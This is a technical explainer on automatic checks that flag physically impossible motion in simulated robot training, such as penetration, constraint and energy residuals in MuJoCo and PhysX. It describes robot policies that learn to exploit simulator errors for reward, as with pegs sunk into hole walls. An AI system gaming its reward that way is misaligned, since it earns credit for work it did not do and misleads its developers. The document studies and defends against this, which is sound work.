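# Automated physical-plausibility checks on simulated training trajectories

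## How a policy earns reward from motion that could not happen

Automated physical-plausibility checks are programs that read the recorded motion of a simulated robot and flag physically impossible motion, such as one solid part passing through another or an object speeding up without a force to cause it. Engineers need them mainly in reinforcement learning, which trains a robot's controller by trial and error, usually in a physics simulator because real robots are slow and break. But a simulator only approximates mechanics, and where the approximation fails, a controller can earn reward for motion no real machine could produce or lose reward for work it did correctly.

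In simulated peg insertion, a policy can earn reward by pushing the peg into the wall of the hole. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained simulated robot arms to insert pegs of 8 to 16 mm into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm, and counted an attempt as a success when the peg ended up in the hole. But the simulator can let the peg and the wall overlap. A peg that reaches the bottom by sinking a millimetre into the wall counts the same as one the arm lined up properly, though the task is much easier with an overlap nearly twice the clearance. Tang and colleagues call such overlaps unavoidable in simulators that handle a lot of contact, and say that a learning controller can exploit them to raise its reward but that the resulting behaviour is unlikely to work on a real robot. They therefore changed their training procedure to discourage overlap.

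Simulator errors can also make a successful attempt count as a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from an evaluation after training, in which a controller called LingBot-VA was tested on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks. The controller placed a can inside a basket and let go. The simulator wrongly registered the can as lying deep inside the basket's wall and pushed the two apart in a single step of 4 simulated milliseconds. The can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot touched it; gravity would have added about 0.04. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. When Zhou and colleagues re-ran the same recorded actions with a gentler separation, the episode passed the benchmark's success check.

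A useful set of checks has to catch both undeserved successes, like the peg, and undeserved failures, like the can. Someone who inspects only high-scoring runs will never see the can. The score also doesn't show which kind of error occurred. On the five RoboTwin tasks where ejections were most common, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes also contained one, mostly because a can that flies up may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of event a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for. They found contact artifacts in 80 of 2,060 LingBot-VA episodes, so the fault is fairly uncommon, and the can is an extreme case because its speed of 22 m/s was the highest among them. The controller was not to blame, since ejections also occurred in RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of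 every object. On the can task, 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations contained one.

All of those counts come from evaluation runs. During training, a policy that loses its reward right after placing the can correctly becomes slightly less likely to place it that way again. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Training inside a simulator

The policy is the learned controller. It is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in observations, such as the arm's joint angles and the peg's position, and outputs an action, such as a small shift of the gripper. An episode is one run of the policy from reset to end, with its states, actions and rewards, and is often called a trajectory or rollout. The reward is a number that a hand-written formula computes from the state of the simulated world, for instance a score for how close the peg is to its target plus a bonus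 for insertion.

Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for the state at step $i$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, then adjusts the network so that actions which led to high totals become more likely, and repeats this a great many times. The formula contains no term for whether the states could occur in the world. If the simulator produces a state and the reward function gives it a high number, training will favour the actions that lead there.

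According to NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals*, the engine updates every object at each discrete time step, using its current state and inputs such as the torques that the policy commands. One such update is a physics step, which lasts 4 ms in RoboTwin and 2 ms in LIBERO and RoboCasa, two other manipulation benchmarks. A control step is one action of the policy and spans tens of physics steps. The two rates matter when building a check because the can's launch took one physics step and happened between two camera frames, so a video shows the can in the air but not what threw it.

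### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

One might hope that a simulator with small and rare errors would be safe. The trouble is that training does not sample the simulator's behaviour evenly. Write $V_\pi(M)$ for the total reward that a policy would earn in the real world $M$, and $V_\pi(\hat{M})$ for what it earns in the simulator $\hat{M}$. Then

$$V_\pi(\hat{M}) = V_\pi(M) + \left[V_\pi(\hat{M}) - V_\pi(M)\right].$$

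Training raises the reward measured in simulation, and it counts gains from simulator error the same as gains from a better policy. Among thousands of slightly different behaviours, those that happen to benefit from an error score higher. The next update shifts the policy towards them, so the following batch of episodes more often visits the states where the simulator is wrong.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can predict 99% of transitions correctly and still fail on a single crucial one, which a policy can then learn to revisit repeatedly. They write about learned simulators, which are neural networks that imitate physics from data. The argument also applies to engines with hand-written equations, because it requires only an error that increases reward and that the policy can reach.

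*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how far this can go with ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. The learned simulators were accurate on recordings held back from their training, and policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in physics instead of the learned model. The 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls, so the simulators had no example to learn from. The failed policies had also moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from that data than those of the original authors' policy.

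Policies have also exploited physics engines that use explicit equations. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) reports that policies in training succeeded on simulated cabinets whose sliding joints rebounded or oscillated after contact. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes an older case, in which heavily tuned training of the half-cheetah, a simulated running figure, produced a solution odd enough to be included in DeepMind's list of systems that game their specifications.

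### Soft and hard contact

Most of the errors that matter for robots occur where things touch. Real solids push back when pressed, but an engine has to simulate this in steps of a few milliseconds, and it often detects only after a step that two bodies overlap. The distance by which they overlap is the penetration depth, and pushing them apart again is depenetration. Two widely used engines handle depenetration quite differently by default.

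MuJoCo, the engine under LIBERO and RoboCasa, treats contact as soft. Its documentation describes each contact as a virtual spring and damper. An overlap $r$ that changes at speed $v$ produces a reference acceleration $-bv - kr$, with stiffness $k$ and damping $b$, and the engine blends this with the acceleration the body would have without the contact. The blend weight, called the impedance $d$, is always below 1, so the contact never fully determines the body's acceleration. A time constant sets how quickly the overlap disappears, and its default of 20 ms spans ten physics steps of 2 ms each.

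RoboTwin runs on NVIDIA's PhysX engine, which treats contact as hard and tries to clear the whole overlap within the current step. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns, under "Overlapping objects explode", that separation in a single time step can lead to large velocities. A body that must travel the depth $\delta$ in the time $\Delta t$ needs a speed of about $\delta/\Delta t$, which is 5 m/s for 20 mm in 4 ms but only 1 m/s for the same distance in 20 ms. Shortening the physics step normally makes a simulation more accurate, but it makes this problem worse, as the same entry notes. The guide recommends a cap on the speed of separation, called the maximum depenetration velocity.

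To compare the engines, Zhou and colleagues put RoboTwin's can inside its basket at 300 resting poses, with no robot or policy in the scene, and let each engine resolve the overlap between can and basket. They counted a pose as throwing the can if the can reached at least 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Time to remove the overlap | Poses that threw the can | Median distance |
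|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 2.6 ms | 91% | 155 cm |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 16.5 ms | 65% | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 169 ms | 0% | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default 20 ms time constant | 38.6 ms | 5% | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, 8 ms time constant | 10.6 ms | 42% | 3.8 cm |

Contact settings matter about as much as the engine. With stiffer contacts, MuJoCo throws the can in 42% of poses. PhysX can also run soft contacts, and NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* describes a spring-and-damper mode available since version 5.1. A designer of checks can therefore infer little from the engine alone without knowing its contact settings. In the benchmark evaluations, ejections on MuJoCo were few and slow, with 2 in 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 in 300 RoboCasa episodes, none faster than 1.6 m/s.

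It would be convenient if any overlap at all were a sign of trouble. In MuJoCo it cannot be, because an object at rest has to sink in slightly before the spring will hold it up. With the default damping and a constant impedance, MuJoCo's documentation gives the depth at rest as

$$r = a\,(1-d)\,\tau^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration the object would have without the contact and $\tau$ is the time constant. For an object that carries only its own weight, $a$ is 9.8 m/s². With $\tau$ at 0.02 s and $d$ at 0.9, the depth is about 0.4 mm; at 0.95, the upper end of the default range, it is about 0.2 mm. A gripper that presses down on the object increases $a$ and deepens the overlap roughly in proportion. MuJoCo's *Computation* defends the design on physical grounds: all real materials deform a little, and robot designers often make the touching parts soft on purpose.

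Slight overlap is also normal in PhysX, despite its harder contacts. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that the contact force increases smoothly as two shapes approach, because an abrupt force would make the scene jitter unless the time step were tiny. The user also sets the rest distance at which stacked shapes settle, and a negative value makes them overlap at rest. Zhou and colleagues point out that neither engine guarantees that a step ends without intersection. A rule that flagged every overlap would therefore flag nearly every episode in which a MuJoCo robot touches anything, so a useful check has to consider how much the shapes overlap, for how long, and with what result.

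### From recording to action

A working check has five stages: recording the episode, measuring quantities that physics constrains, comparing them with thresholds, confirming any apparent violations, and acting on those that are confirmed.

A recorder has to log every physics step, because logging once per control step can miss the whole event. Zhou and colleagues store the motor commands before each step and, after it, the position and velocity of every body and the impulse and depth of every contact. Recording did not change any of the 59 object trajectories in a comparison run, but it added 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing to each 4 ms step on RoboTwin's simulator. That is acceptable for a benchmark of a few thousand episodes. Training covers far more steps, so the designer has to choose early which quantities are worth the time to record.

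The checks measure penetration depth, constraint residuals, energy residuals, and speeds and sudden changes of velocity. A constraint residual is the amount by which a state breaks a rule it should satisfy exactly, such as a joint limit or a closed linkage. An energy residual is the change in mechanical energy that remains after accounting for the work of motors and other external forces and the losses to friction, damping and impact. The can, for example, gained 2.4 joules with no robot link touching it. Speeds and sudden changes of velocity are the simplest to compute and would have been enough to detect the can's motion, but a peg that slides slowly through a wall shows up only in the penetration depth.

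When a measurement crosses its threshold, the check flags the episode as possibly containing unphysical motion. A flag on legitimate motion is a false alarm. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of cases of unphysical motion that get flagged. Tightening the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision.

An episode that raises no flag may still be unrealistic, because the checks test whether the motion obeys the simulator's rules, and those rules can differ from real physics. In *PGDG* (2026), two-armed robots ran policies trained on simulated data, and the most common failure on real hardware was an object slipping unexpectedly. The simulator modelled a cardboard box as rigid, but the real box dented at its surfaces and edges, which reduced the friction of the grip. The simulated box would pass every check described here, because a rigid box with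 too much friction doesn't overlap other objects or create energy.

Confirmation separates real faults from false alarms and takes up more of the work than one might expect. On two of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, human reviewers judged fewer than a third of the checked flags to be real artifacts. The strongest tool is exact replay, which re-runs a recorded episode, reproducing every state bit for bit. An engineer can then change one solver setting just before the suspect moment and see whether the outcome changes, as it did for the can.

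How to handle a flagged episode depends on whether the policy is still learning. In an evaluation, the operator can correct the score, or repair the engine and rerun the benchmark. In training, the code must drop the episode, reduce its weight or let it through before the next policy update. Dropping the peg's episode removes a reward that the policy did not earn, but dropping the can's episode removes only a false penalty and leaves the correct placement unrewarded.

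## Measuring penetration depth and constraint violations

A check can read the depth of an overlap from the engine's contact report or compute it from the recorded poses and the meshes. Reading the report takes almost no extra time, because the engine already computes a depth for each contact to push the bodies apart. Computing the depth from the meshes is slower, but it still gives an answer when the engine's collision detection is at fault.

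### Reading the engine's contact report

MuJoCo's documentation defines a contact's distance as positive when the two shapes are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. The penetration depth is this distance with its sign reversed, or zero if the shapes are apart. Positive distances are common because engines list contacts before the shapes meet. In RoboTwin's simulator, every shape has a contact offset of 10 mm, so a pair can be listed while still almost 20 mm apart. Code that counts contacts without checking their distances will therefore report overlaps between shapes that aren't touching.

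The contact report covers only the pairs of shapes that the engine tests. MuJoCo skips pairs on the same body, pairs that the scene's author has excluded and, by default, pairs on a moving parent and its child, such as two neighbouring links of an arm. A forearm could therefore fold back through the upper arm without appearing in the report. The report also omits sleeping objects. Sleep is an optional speed-up for stationary objects, and an object can start an episode asleep while deep inside another one. On a GPU, the user may also have to set the size of the constraint buffer in advance, and Isaac Sim's *Solver Transitioning* warns that a buffer that is too small may cause missed contacts.

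The depth is also measured between collision shapes, which often differ from the meshes on screen. MuJoCo normally replaces each mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, so a socket loses its hole. To simulate insertion, users usually build the socket from several convex pieces, and the reported depth then applies to one of those pieces.

### Computing the depth from the meshes

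An independent measurement usually starts from signed distance. The signed distance $\phi(x)$ is the distance from a point $x$ to the nearest surface of a solid, positive outside the solid and negative inside. A point with $\phi = -0.8$ mm is 0.8 mm below the surface.

The peg-insertion work of Tang and colleagues applies this idea to a plug (the peg) and a socket. Their module runs on the GPU and takes the two meshes and the two poses, meaning positions and orientations:

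1. Sample 1,000 points on the surface of the plug or inside it.
2. Transform the points into the socket's frame of reference.
3. For each point, find the closest point on the socket's mesh.
4. If the plug point lies inside the socket's solid material, compute the distance between the two.
5. Return the largest of these distances.

If $v_i$ are the sampled points in the plug's own frame, $T_p$ and $T_s$ the poses of plug and socket, and $\phi_s$ the signed distance to the socket, the result is

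$$\delta = \max_i\, \max\left(0,\; -\phi_s\!\left(T_s^{-1} T_p\, v_i\right)\right).$$

During training, Tang and colleagues use this depth to discard an episode's return or reduce its weight.

The module finds the maximum over points at a single pair of poses, so finding the worst moment of an episode requires running it at many steps and keeping the largest result. This need not take too much computation. Tang and colleagues evaluate signed distances for their reward at 1,000 surface points in every time step of every parallel environment. This is feasible because they compute the distances once on a dense grid and then look them up. A depth check could do the same with a grid for the socket, though its accuracy would then depend on the size of the grid cells.

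Sampling tends to underestimate the depth. A peg 8 mm across and 50 mm long has about 1,360 mm² of surface, so even if all 1,000 points lie on the surface, they are a little over 1 mm apart. An edge of the socket can press in between them. Also sampling the socket and testing its points against the peg catches some of these cases.

Signed distance underestimates penetration more when walls are thin. A point halfway through a 2 mm wall is only 1 mm from open air, so the measured depth can never exceed 1 mm, however far the peg has gone through. Tang and colleagues' rule, which discards episodes with penetration deeper than 1 mm, would never trigger on such a wall.

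Collision engines measure the overlap between two convex shapes as the shortest shift that would separate them. The Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm (GJK) finds the shapes' closest points by repeatedly refining a simple figure, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, built from differences between points of the two shapes. If the shapes overlap, the Expanding Polytope Algorithm (EPA) grows that figure outwards until it finds the shortest shift. Because the shift has to move the whole body clear, this depth doesn't level off inside a thin wall as signed distance does. An 8 mm long peg centred in a 2 mm thick wall and perpendicular to it is 5 mm deep by this measure and 1 mm deep by signed distance, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be used for the other.

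GJK and EPA can also run outside a simulator. Tao, Liu and Ling (2025), in *The Last Mile to Production Readiness*, used them to find limbs that pass through each other in motion captured from video of people. Captured motion has no contact solver, so they could only get penetration depth from the meshes. At each time step they took the largest depth over all pairs of body parts, and they found it an effective indicator of how flawed a clip was.

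### When the two measurements disagree

In one LIBERO evaluation run, a policy was putting a mug into a microwave when MuJoCo reported a contact 242.8 mm deep between the mug and a plate of the microwave, with a force of 412 N. But MuJoCo's distance query gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s and the episode failed. Zhou and colleagues found the case but do not identify its cause.

The larger number is geometrically impossible. The shortest shift that separates two shapes can't exceed half their combined width, measured in any direction. For a mug 100 mm wide and a panel 20 mm thick, that limit is 60 mm. A check can compute this limit once for each pair of collision shapes and treat any larger reported depth as an engine error.

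The software version may have played a part. The run used MuJoCo 3.2.3, which, according to the release notes, introduced a new collision pipeline but did not yet make it the default. The documentation says that the older pipeline returns wrong distances unless the shapes are very close together relative to their size, while the new one, based on GJK, is correct at all distances. Nobody has shown that this explains the mug. The distance query may also be unreliable, since a later MuJoCo release fixed a bug in the computed distance between two boxes.

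Zhou and colleagues traced the cause of false overlaps between the can and basket on RoboTwin. When the can was ejected in evaluation, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm. In the 35 episodes they examined closely, the two collision pieces were a median of 15 mm apart at the start of the step in which the can was ejected, and the can moved less than 1 mm during that step. PhysX 5.3.1 runs a version of GJK that treats triangles below a fixed size as degenerate, and small pieces of a thin wall fall below that size. The search then stops too early, and the engine can select a face on the wrong side of a piece. The depth it reports is the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed 20 false contacts with the smaller threshold from PhysX 5.4.0, all 20 disappeared, while 4 real overlaps kept their depth.

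The can was never inside the wall, so a check based only on the meshes would have found nothing wrong. A check based only on the contact report would have wrongly reported an overlap, and its user might have blamed the policy. It therefore helps to record both measurements for at least a sample of episodes.

| Contact report | Meshes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep overlap | Deep overlap | The bodies really overlap, like a peg forced into a wall |
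| Deep overlap | No overlap | The engine has produced a false contact |
| No overlap | Deep overlap | The engine doesn't test this pair, or has missed the contact |

Mesh distances at every step may be too slow for training. A cheaper test uses the fact that a real overlap can't grow faster than the bodies move. If $\delta_t$ is the reported depth after step $t$, and $m_t$ is the furthest that any points of the two bodies moved relative to each other in that step, then

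$$\delta_t \le \delta_{t-1} + m_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for small numerical errors. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for 832 events from evaluation runs on RoboLab, another benchmark that uses PhysX. In 609 of them the reported depth was under 3 mm, and in 163 it fitted the motion. In the other 60 it exceeded the motion by more than 2 mm. One of these involved a bottle of salad dressing and a gripper finger, which reached 30 mm of overlap in a single step while the bottle moved 0.1 mm. The test needs only poses and contacts, which the recorder stores anyway, so it is probably the best first check to add to a contact report.

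### From physics steps to an episode

A training loop usually needs one or two numbers per episode. The three obvious candidates are the maximum depth, the depth summed over time, and the share of steps in which the depth exceeds some limit $\delta_{\text{lim}}$:

$$D = \max_t \delta_t, \qquad I = \sum_t \delta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : \delta_t > \delta_{\text{lim}}\}.$$

Three hypothetical episodes each last 10 seconds, with 4 ms physics steps and a 1 mm penetration limit. In the first, a false contact 21.5 mm deep lasts for one step. In the second, a policy holds a peg 1.5 mm inside a wall for two seconds. In the third, an object rests on a table for eight seconds with a harmless overlap of 0.4 mm.

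| Episode | Maximum | Time integral | Share of steps above 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False contact, one step | 21.5 mm | 0.09 mm·s | 0.04% |
| Peg in the wall, 2 s | 1.5 mm | 3.0 mm·s | 20% |
| Object at rest, 8 s | 0.4 mm | 3.2 mm·s | 0% |

The integral ranks the harmless object above the cheating peg and almost misses the false contact. Subtracting an allowance for resting overlap at each step, and counting only the excess, largely fixes the ranking. With an allowance of 0.5 mm, the peg scores 2.0 and the object zero. The maximum catches the false contact but doesn't account for duration, so a single bad reading can fail an otherwise sound episode. The share of steps over the limit doesn't reflect how far the depth exceeds it. The share also depends on episode length, so a policy can lower it by standing still after a violation. Recording both the maximum and the share covers most of what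 either one misses, and updating them at every step takes little compute.

Published figures also mix these summaries. In *BayesFP*, Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026) tested whether policies steer a robot around obstacles, and measured violations by summing the gripper's depth inside the obstacle over all steps of an evaluation episode. They note that a larger total can mean the gripper went deeper, stayed inside longer or both. Their main results give collision rates per trajectory for two policies but per time step for a third, which collided too often for the per-trajectory rate to be useful. The rates of 30% for one policy and 4.7% for another in these results are therefore not directly comparable.

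A check should record penetration depth at reset as a property of the scene, and start the episode's statistics when the policy takes over. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored initial states, Zhou and colleagues found objects placed inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes them out within about 10 ms, and they come to rest before the policy acts. If the maximum depth included this period, the check would flag every episode of all ten LIBERO-Object tasks for penetration the policy didn't cause.

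None of the three summaries can detect an overlap that occurs between two steps. At 4 ms per step, a point moving faster than 0.5 m/s can jump across a 2 mm wall, the thickness of the walls of a test-tube rack in the RoboDojo benchmark. An 8 mm peg moving sideways has to travel 10 mm to clear the wall completely, so it needs 2.5 m/s to do so in one step. But if the recorder stores only one state per control step, which is ten physics steps on RoboDojo, the peg can cross undetected at 0.25 m/s. To catch such crossings, a check has to test whether the line from each sampled point's previous position to its current one, measured relative to the wall, passes through the wall.

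### Overlap at rest

Suppose a contact behaves like an ordinary spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. A body of 1 kg weighs 9.8 N, so it sinks until the spring pushes back with the same force, at a depth of

$$\delta = \frac{mg}{k} = \frac{9.8}{10{,}000}\ \text{m} \approx 1\ \text{mm}.$$

A 10 kg body on the same spring would sink 1 cm. Neither depth is an error, but a 1 mm limit would flag the heavier body for as long as it rested there.

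MuJoCo instead sets this depth through the time constant $\tau$, the impedance $d$ and a damping ratio, which Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* lists as 1 by default. The earlier formula for the depth at rest, $a(1-d)\tau^2$, doesn't include mass. A 1 kg block and a 10 kg block both sink about 0.4 mm when $d$ is 0.9, because MuJoCo in effect gives the heavier block a stiffer spring, about 250,000 N/m compared with about 25,000 N/m for the lighter one. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* explains that the Genesis simulator follows the same convention so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. Reproducing the plain spring's 1 mm depth would require raising the time constant to about 32 ms.

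A gripper's force doesn't cancel out in this way, because the same push accelerates a light object more. Suppose a gripper presses down with 1 N on a 10 g can supported by a single contact point. Without the contact, the can would accelerate at about 110 m/s², and with $d$ at 0.95 the formula gives a depth of 2.2 mm. This is eleven times the can's resting depth under its own weight, even though the robot has done nothing unusual. Several contact points would share the load and reduce the depth. Objects in simulated kitchens are often this light, so a single depth limit for a whole benchmark will tend to flag the lightest ones.

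Several other settings shift the depth. MuJoCo's margin makes the contact force begin before the shapes touch, so with a margin of 1 mm the block from the example would rest about 0.6 mm above the table. A negative margin makes the block sink further. In MuJoCo's equations the stiffness multiplies a distance to give an acceleration, so a value of 10,000 doesn't mean 10,000 N/m, and with $d$ at 0.9 it lets an object sink only about 0.1 mm. Newton, an engine that can pass its scenes to MuJoCo's solver, converts its own contact stiffness and damping into a time constant and damping ratio, and uses MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero or negative. A designer should calculate with the values that reach the solver, and confirm the result by letting the objects settle with no policy running.

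The shape of the collision geometry also affects penetration depth. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes training a small robot arm to lift a cube in MuJoCo. The gripper sank visibly further into the cube when its collision shape was a detailed mesh than when it was a plain box, with the same solver and friction settings. Frizza had earlier stiffened the contacts to reduce the overlap, but this contributed to crashes during training. MuJoCo also limits how stiff the contacts can be, because it rejects time constants shorter than two physics steps.

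### Joint limits, linkages and friction

Two bodies that overlap break one rule of the simulated world, and a constraint residual can be defined for the others in the same way. For a hinge or sliding joint with position $q$ and range from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$, the violation is

$$e = \max(0,\; q_{\min} - q,\; q - q_{\max}).$$

MuJoCo stores a joint's distance to its nearer limit, which turns negative once the joint passes that limit. Joint limits in MuJoCo are soft constraints, like contacts, so an arm pressing against its end stop will show a small violation the whole time. For a ball joint, the limit applies to the total angle of rotation.

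Closed linkages need closer checking than ordinary joints. MuJoCo describes a robot by its joint angles, so an elbow can't separate however badly the simulation goes. But many grippers move their fingers through a four-bar linkage, and the engine has to close that loop with an extra constraint that can stretch under load. If the constraint pins two points together, its residual is the vector between them. If it welds two bodies, there is also a rotation error, which MuJoCo stores as $\sin(\theta/2)$ times the axis of rotation, where $\theta$ is the angle between the actual and the intended orientation. A value of 0.01 therefore means about 1.1 degrees, twice what it would mean as an angle in radians. According to the documentation, this constraint becomes weak as the error approaches 180 degrees, so a weld that has twisted that far may not recover. Some models instead couple two joints through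 a polynomial, and the residual is then the difference between the first joint's position and the value the polynomial gives for it from the second joint's position. Since some of these residuals are lengths and others angles, a check should compare each with its own tolerance before combining them.

Engines commonly store an orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to one. The residual is the difference between the quaternion's length and one. In MuJoCo it is rarely informative about the physics, because the engine normalizes all quaternions at every step. The check takes one line of code and is still useful for recordings that have passed through other software and for learned simulators, which have no built-in normalization.

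Friction has a limit of its own. A contact that presses with a normal force $f_1$ can resist sliding with at most $\mu f_1$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, so 10 N of pressure at $\mu = 0.5$ can hold 5 N. The allowed forces form a cone, and with sideways forces $f_2$ and $f_3$ the violation is

$$e = \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{f_2^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{f_3^2}{\mu_2^2}} - f_1\right).$$

MuJoCo can also approximate the friction cone with a pyramid, but the pyramid lies inside the cone, so the same test works for both. The solver is supposed to keep contact forces inside the cone, so a violation usually points to a solver that stopped too early or a mistake in the recording. With the `fwdinv` flag on, MuJoCo checks for the first problem by computing the forces a second time from the resulting accelerations and storing the difference. A large difference means that the solver isn't converging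 well. The friction test doesn't apply to contacts with adhesion, because they can legitimately pull.

Keeping contact forces inside the friction cone doesn't guarantee a believable grip, because soft contacts still let objects slip slowly. Zhou and colleagues saw the opposite fault on RoboLab, where objects hung from a single finger of a fully open gripper. They searched for such cases using motion instead of forces. Their rule flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. It flagged 179 of 4,800 evaluation episodes, and in 10 of the 20 clips they checked by eye, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it.

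### Invalid states and engine warnings

The most basic failure is a state that contains infinite values or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). At the start of each step, MuJoCo checks positions and velocities for these and for unacceptably large values, using `mj_checkPos` and `mj_checkVel`. It runs the same check on accelerations with `mj_checkAcc` before advancing the state. If a check fails, MuJoCo raises a warning and resets the simulation.

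That reset can hide the problem from a check that only searches the recording for NaN. The state jumps back to the initial pose, the values look normal again, and unless the training code checks for the warning, the episode continues and keeps collecting reward. A recorder should therefore store the engine's warnings after every step, and the code should end the episode as soon as one appears. dm_control, Google DeepMind's Python library for MuJoCo, similarly turns such warnings into an error called `PhysicsError`. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, provides termination conditions for joint positions and velocities outside their limits and for contact forces on parts that shouldn't touch anything. The user has to add these to a task and choose their limits.

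Some of Frizza's training runs crashed because NaN or infinite values had entered the simulation state. A guard function had saved the 100 time steps before each crash, and these showed the robot intersecting itself. Frizza made self-intersection a termination condition, which helped a lot, but occasional crashes remained. Further recordings showed the gripper squeezing the block against the robot's base until the block shot out at high speed. After changing the gripper's shape and friction settings, Frizza returned the contacts to their default stiffness, which made the crashes very rare. A check for non-finite values alone would have caught each failure only at its final step, well after the overlap that caused it.

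Termination conditions can also cause a depth check to miss violations. In mjlab, the robot-learning framework that Frizza used, the call that ends an episode also resets the environment and returns the first observation of the next episode. A depth check that reads this observation misses the state that triggered the termination. According to mjlab's *Changelog*, version 1.3.0 (April 2026) added an `auto_reset` setting, which is on by default. With it off, the call returns the true final state, and the training code must reset the environment before the next step.

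## Checking energy and momentum

Energy and momentum checks find motion without a sufficient cause, such as an object that speeds up when nothing has pushed it hard enough, whereas geometric checks find positions that break a rule.

A working robot doesn't conserve energy, because its motors add energy at every step and friction and damping remove it. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) searched recordings of two simulated running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, for any simple formula whose value stayed constant. The robots followed a random policy, with no training, and no formula stayed constant across episodes. A rule requiring constant total energy would flag nearly every step of such recordings, so an energy check has to compare the change in energy with the work that caused it.

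### The power balance

Over one physics step, the energy residual is

$$\epsilon = \Delta K + \Delta U - W_{\text{act}} - W_{\text{ext}} + D,$$

where $K$ is kinetic energy, $U$ is potential energy, $W_{\text{act}}$ is the work of the motors, $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the work of other external forces, and $D$ is the energy lost to damping, friction and impact. If the simulation is sound and the recording is complete, $\epsilon$ stays near zero.

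The balance follows from the equations of motion, which MuJoCo's documentation writes as

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^\top f.$$

Here $M$ is the inertia matrix and $v$ the vector of joint velocities. The vector $c$ contains gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, $\tau$ the forces from motors, springs, dampers and the user, and $f$ the forces from contacts and other constraints. The matrix $J$ converts joint velocities into velocities at the contacts. Multiplying by $v$ turns the forces into power. The Coriolis and centrifugal terms cancel against the change in $M$, and the gravity term becomes the change in gravitational energy $U_g$, which leaves

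$$\frac{d}{dt}(K+U_g) = v^\top \tau + (Jv)^\top f.$$

The engine computes the motion from the contact forces $f$, so this equation will balance almost automatically if the check reads the same forces and counts all their work. Even the can thrown out of its basket would pass, because the recorded contact impulse explains its speed. A residual computed this way mostly reveals integrator errors and missing data. To find unphysical motion, the check must also test the sign of $D$. A contact with a stationary surface can remove energy or store it briefly, but it can't add any overall. If $D$ is clearly negative over the whole of such a contact, the simulator has created energy.

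### Computing the terms

MuJoCo provides most of the quantities directly. In the table, $h$ is the length of the physics step and $\bar v$ is the average of the velocities at its start and end.

| Term | Calculation | MuJoCo field |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | $\tfrac12 v^\top M v$ | `qM`, `qvel` |
| Potential energy | Gravity plus springs | `energy[0]` |
| Motor work | $h\,\bar v^\top$ (motor forces) | `qfrc_actuator` |
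| Work of applied forces | $h\,\bar v^\top$ (applied forces) | `qfrc_applied`, `xfrc_applied` |
| Damping loss | $-h\,\bar v^\top$ (damper forces) | `qfrc_damper` |
| Loss at contacts and joint limits | $-h\,(J\bar v)^\top f$ | `efc_J`, `efc_force` |

Averaging the two velocities makes the check much more accurate. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this on a damped version of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links. They applied random torques and tried to recover the damping coefficients from the recorded states and torques alone. The method worked in 14 of 15 configurations, with errors of at most 0.33%, when they used the average power over each step. It worked in only 2 when they used the power at the start of the step, and the estimated damping was wrong by up to 96%. The start-of-step formula has an error proportional to $h^2$, which is easy to mistake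 for real damping, while averaging reduces the error to order $h^3$.

Calculating motor work requires the force at the joint, which often differs from the policy's action. If the policy outputs a target angle, a servo turns that target into a force that also depends on the joint's current position and velocity. Multiplying the action by the joint velocity would then give a number with no physical meaning. Zhou and colleagues record both the targets and the forces of the joint drives on PhysX. They merge all contacts between two bodies into one record, which is enough to measure the total impulse but not to compute the exact work on a spinning object, because its contact points move at different velocities.

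The check should compute kinetic energy from the engine's own inertia matrix, because many robot models add the inertia of the spinning motor rotors to that matrix. A sum over the masses and speeds of the links leaves out the rotor inertia.

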